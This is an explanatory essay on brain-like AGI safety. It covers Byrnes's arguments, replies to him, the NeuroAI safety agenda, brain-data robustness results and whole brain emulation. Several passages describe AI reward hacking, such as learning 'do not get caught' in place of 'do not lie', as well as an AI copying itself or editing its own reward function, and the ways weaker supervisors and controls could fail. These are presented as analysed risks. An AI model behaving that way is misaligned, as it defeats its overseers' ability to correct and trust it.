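Byrnes (2022), in *Intro to brain-like AGI safety 12. Two paths forward*, describes two approaches to aligning brain-like AGI. In "controlled AGI", designers decide what the system should want, such as to design a better solar cell without harmful side effects, and shape its motives to match. In "social-instinct AGI", designers work out which innate drives make people care about one another and build those drives into the machine, perhaps leaving out rage and the desire for power. They would then rely on the process that produced the machine's goals instead of choosing each goal themselves.

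Byrnes is more hopeful about giving AGI social instincts than about controlling it, because humans show that such instincts can produce kindness, while no example of a controlled AGI exists. But he sees no guarantee that the instincts would make a machine kind. The machine would not grow up in a human body or community, researchers would probably copy the instincts incompletely, and the same circuits may produce both kind and unkind impulses. Competition could also reward companies that replaced generous machines with selfish ones.

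Byrnes rejects the idea that developers could simply raise an AI in a loving family. People have tried this with wolves and chimpanzees, sometimes with violent results, because the animals lack the instincts that let a human child respond to such an upbringing. He also argues that a machine that keeps learning would leave its upbringing behind, much as a grown child in a distant city settles into whatever habits work there. He thinks childhood would still have some influence, especially if the machine could make permanent changes to itself early on.

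Both routes are still only research plans. The neuroscience behind the social-instinct route can be tested in animals, but the claim that copied instincts would produce a trustworthy machine is untested because nobody has built one.

### Why Byrnes thinks it would be more dangerous

Byrnes accepts that language models usually behave decently, and he attributes this to how they are trained. They get most of their abilities by learning to predict text that people wrote, and a model that predicts the next word can also write it, so it picks up human habits along with the skill. A brain-like system would not copy people in this way. If it saw a man queuing for ice cream, it would learn that queues lead to ice cream, but it would join one only if it already wanted ice cream. Likewise, it would learn how kindness works by watching kind people, but this would not make it kind.

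He attributes 99% of a language model's skill to imitation, and illustrates this with made-up odds of producing a difficult proof. The odds rise from 10⁻⁵⁰ in an untrained model to 0.1% after it has learned to predict text, and to 30% after all further training. Text prediction therefore accounts for 47 of the 49.5 factors of ten. But this count credits imitation with every step from random characters to readable mathematics, and the 300-fold increase from further training matters most to someone who needs the proof.

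Byrnes's second concern is that a reward function has to state a goal exactly, and a capable learner will find any gaps. Researchers have seen this happen many times in small experiments. One program learned to pause Tetris forever so that it would never lose, and another scored points in a boat race in a way its designers had not intended. If overseers punish a system whenever they catch it lying, the reward fits "do not get caught" as well as "do not lie". He thinks a powerful learner would adopt the first rule.

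A system that plans ahead has to judge plans it has never tried, using a learned estimate of their value that may be wrong. Ordinarily the real reward corrects the estimate after the system acts, but it cannot do so in time if the plan was to copy itself to another computer or edit its own reward function.

The third problem is continual learning. A brain-like system would change its weights as it worked things out, so its options and ways of thinking would change as well. Byrnes argues that this defeats plans to have a weaker, trusted AI supervise a stronger one. If the stronger system has spent six months building a company, the supervisor cannot judge one of that system's decisions without learning most of what the system has learned, and that could change the supervisor too.

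Experiments have demonstrated both loopholes in reward functions and the effects of later training on language models. But the conclusion that a brain-like AGI would scheme against people extends those findings to a far more capable system of a different kind. Byrnes is less pessimistic than some others who expect disaster. Evolution shaped human behaviour indirectly, through drives that act over a lifetime, while programmers could write the drives themselves. He guesses that the human drives for compassion and for following norms would fit into dozens to hundreds of lines of readable code.

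### Replies to Byrnes

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied in the comments on *Foom & Doom 2* that many current safety methods would carry over to brain-like systems, including training on human feedback, interpretability, and control (limiting and monitoring an AI that might be hostile). He also expects the change to be gradual, with weaker versions arriving first and language models probably serving as components. Researchers could then test their methods before the stakes became extreme. If a brain-like system instead improved very quickly, as Byrnes expects, they would have little time to do so.

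Another exchange concerned whether good motives would survive when an AI builds its successor. One commenter pointed out that an AI with a rule against murder need not give its successor the same rule, whereas an AI that wants more people to live has a strong reason to build a successor that wants this too. The reply was that a system with real integrity, told to pass its principles on, would do so. Both sides accepted that such principles could last under the right conditions, but they disagreed about whether anyone knows how to create those conditions.

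Byrnes (2026) extended his argument to artificial superintelligence (ASI), AI far more capable than people, in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*. He claims that an AI can do impressive things only by imitating people or by pursuing goals. In his view, imitation cannot take an AI far beyond human knowledge, so a superintelligence would have to pursue goals, and it would do so ruthlessly unless its designers found a way to prevent this.

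One commenter replied that developers could keep training a system's character for as long as it kept learning. Byrnes answered that the system would need some measure of success to learn from, and that this would eventually outweigh the decency it had acquired from human text. If a model starts with 10 units of training on human text and then learns from 990 units of its own experience, the human text makes up 1% of the total. If developers instead devote 5% of all the later training to character, character training stays near 5% of the total however long the model runs. Experiments would have to show whether 5% is enough, since a small amount of training can change behaviour a great deal, as Qi's ten examples did for the worse.

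*My research agenda and work* instead forecasts that the first transformative AI will be "loosely brainlike", meaning a language model with added human-like abilities. Recent progress favours this view. Language models now prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove, which is further from imitation than Byrnes's account would suggest. However, developers have also relied more on rewarding the models for success, which Byrnes predicted would make them less trustworthy. If he is right, the danger he describes could arise without a brain-like system.

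### The NeuroAI safety agenda

Other researchers want to borrow particular features of the brain without building a whole brain-like mind. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024) assesses eight brain-inspired proposals and sorts most of them by three aims: robustness (handling unexpected situations safely), specification (getting an AI to do what people mean), and assurance (being able to check that it does). Proposals under "simulation" try to reproduce a mind with all its useful properties at once.

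| Proposal | Aim |
|---|---|
| Model how the senses respond to the world, and copy what makes them reliable | Robustness |
| Train a model of a whole animal or person on recordings of brain activity and behaviour | Simulation |
| Simulate brains in detail from wiring maps and recordings | Simulation |
| Scale up programs based on theories of human reasoning | Simulation, assurance |
| Fine-tune AI systems on brain data | Specification, robustness |
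| Train AI through stages modelled on evolution | Specification |
| Work out the brain's own learning goals and rewards | Specification |
| Use neuroscience methods to interpret AI | Assurance |

Byrnes's search for the code behind compassion belongs with the work on the brain's rewards. Mineault and colleagues recommend copying useful human traits, such as reliable perception and the ability to cooperate, and leaving out known faults, such as waging war and favouring one's own group. They also describe many of the proposals as embryonic, with the main arguments made in blog posts and short presentations.

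The proposal closest to practical engineering is a sensory "digital twin", a network that predicts how an animal's neurons respond to any picture. Combining results from ten studies, Mineault and colleagues projected that explaining 80% of the predictable variation in responses would take 3 hours of recording for the primary visual cortex of macaques, 8 for the same area in mice and 26 for V4, a later visual area in macaques. A single session with current electrodes lasts three to four hours. Pooling data across animals reduces the recording needed from each new one. A model trained on eight mice and about 66,000 neurons needed only 16 minutes of data from a new mouse to match one trained on 76 minutes of that mouse's own data. The projections cover pictures like those used in training, and a human twin is more speculative.

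### Vision networks trained with brain data

An attacker can change a picture of a cat so slightly that people don't notice, yet an image-recognition network mistakes it for something else. Small changes to many pixels can add up. For example, if a unit adds up 10,000 pixels with weights of 0.01 or −0.01, changing each pixel by 0.01 in the direction of its weight shifts the sum by 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 1, which may be enough to change the answer. The standard defence, adversarial training, trains the network on such altered pictures. It takes an enormous amount of computing, and the best results still fall short of human performance.

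Several groups have tried to give artificial networks the brain's resistance to these attacks. Some trained a network to recognise objects while also making its internal activity resemble an animal's or predicting the responses of the animal's neurons. Another group put a layer modelled on the primary visual cortex in front of an ordinary network. Mineault and colleagues compiled the gains in resistance over the same networks without the brain data or the added layer.

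| Brain data | Network and test | Gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 mouse neurons | ResNet-18, small photographs with random noise | 22.5% |
| 8,000 mouse neurons | ResNet-34, harder set of small photographs with random noise | 12.9% |
| 188 macaque neurons | CORnet-S, attacked images like those in training | 13.3–20.9% |
| 188 macaque neurons | CORnet-S, attacked photographs of a new kind | 9.6–11.1% |
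| 102 macaque neurons, used to design a layer | ResNet50, strongly attacked ImageNet photographs | 37.1% |
| 102 macaque neurons, used to design a layer | AlexNet, strongly attacked ImageNet photographs | 18.1% |
| 458 macaque neurons | VGG-19, distorted photographs | 9.0% |

These experimental gains appeared with data from two species and several networks, but most of the studies compared their networks with ones that had no defence. Mineault and colleagues therefore ran simulations that included adversarial training. They trained a small network to resist attacks and used it as a stand-in for the brain. They then trained a second network on either the first one's answers alone or its answers and internal activity.

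On a simple synthetic task, with the smallest training set, a network trained on answers alone classified 45% of attacked examples correctly. Matching the internal activity raised this to 62%, but adversarial training reached 68%. Combining the two added at most about one percentage point, which developers could also gain by roughly doubling the computing. On a set of small photographs, the benefit of matching internal activity shrank and then vanished as more noise was added to the recorded activity. Recordings from real brains are noisy, so this result matters for the whole approach.

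Mineault and colleagues concluded that brain data offer only a "rather narrow" direct route to robustness, though studying how the brain achieves it might still inspire better algorithms. They noted that nobody seemed to have tried the most direct test, training a network at scale only to imitate neurons and then attacking it. Success would help an AI see more as people do and prevent some dangerous mistakes, but it would not change the AI's goals.

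### Copying a human mind

Emulation seems more promising, because a sufficiently accurate copy of a person would have that person's values. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave three reasons why emulation might be a safer way to reach AGI. People could predict an emulation's behavior from their long experience of other people. The emulation would inherit human motives. The work would also need so much scanning equipment and computing that governments could detect it in advance.

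Each reason has a weakness, as Mineault and colleagues point out. Experience with people may be a poor guide to an emulation that runs much faster than a person. At the 1,000-fold speed of BrainScaleS-2, an emulation would live through a year in less than nine hours. Human motives include aggression and a desire for power. Progress could also come suddenly if a coarse simulation proved good enough to help build the next one.

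The copy might also be inaccurate, because wiring maps leave out the strengths of synapses. An emulation with slightly wrong strengths might keep someone's vocabulary but lose their restraint. Nobody can test how much error it would take to change a personality until someone emulates an animal with a recognisable character. Even a perfect copy would begin to differ from the original once their experiences differed.

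Supporters reply that emulation only has to be safer than the alternatives. Choosing whom to copy would give developers some control, and a human mind already has the capacity to care about others, which Byrnes thinks programmers do not know how to write. This is the best argument for any brain-like route to alignment, but it depends on far more accurate brain simulation than is now possible. Mineault and colleagues report that workshop participants judged emulation potentially the most useful contribution neuroscience could make to AI safety, and the least feasible. Mineault's group suggests instead training models on recordings of brain activity and behaviour, much as language models acquired many human abilities by imitating text. Such a model might copy a person's usual behaviour but not the motives that guide them in unfamiliar situations.

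### Using emulations to build safer AI

Some researchers have treated emulation as a temporary stage. Anna Salamon's 2011 *Can Whole Brain Emulation help us build safe AGI?* suggested that developers could use psychology to choose whom to copy and design institutions that gave the copies good incentives. Because emulations could run fast and in many copies, they could also monitor later, less human-like systems. *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, by Salamon and Carl Shulman, argued that a world with emulations would not be stable but might help people build safe AI.

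The same speed and ease of copying make untrustworthy emulations dangerous. Shulman (2012), in *Could we use untrustworthy human brain emulations to make trustworthy ones?*, warned that emulations could multiply extremely fast and create more capable successors. The first widely used ones should therefore be mentally stable, loyal and humane. Commercial pressure works against this, because a damaged or distorted emulation might be able to do profitable work years before anyone could make a faithful one.

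Emulation also adds a dangerous transition of its own. If going straight to advanced AI carried a 10% risk of catastrophe and introducing emulations carried 5%, emulations would have to cut the risk from the AI that followed to below about 5.3% to reduce the total risk, since 0.95 × 0.947 is about 0.90. Nobody has a sound estimate of any of these numbers, but supporters need to show both that emulations are safer than other AI and that they would make the next step much safer.

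### What emulation research might produce first

Bostrom's largest worry about projects to emulate the brain was that, long before they could copy a whole person, researchers might learn enough about the cortex to build a powerful AI from its parts. He called this neuromorphic AI, by which he meant algorithms taken from the brain rather than chips such as Loihi, and he thought it could be the least safe route of all. An emulation would have human motives, and an AI designed from scratch might have goals its builders understood, but a machine assembled from half-understood parts of a brain might have neither. Byrnes's brain-like AGI, which copies the brain's learning system without the drives that make people care about others, is close to what Bostrom feared.

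*A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* argues that the research itself could expose dangerous brain algorithms. It makes an exception if another group has already discovered the algorithms but has not yet turned them into an AI. An emulation project would then add little danger and might be worth racing to finish.

There is little evidence for this fear so far. Blue Brain and the Human Brain Project spent years modelling brain tissue without finding a learning method that AI developers wanted. But neither project discovered how the cortex learns, so we can't infer from their history what would happen if one did. Ordinary deep learning has advanced so quickly that emulation may arrive too late to influence the first very capable systems, unless those systems speed up neuroscience.

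The fear also affects whether researchers should publish. Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) argued that open development would make emulation safer if people could secure the computers running it, and possibly more dangerous if they could not. They tentatively favoured open science and open-source code. That advice addresses the danger that someone might steal or misuse an emulation. If the danger lies in the brain's learning algorithms, secure computers would not help once a paper had described those algorithms.
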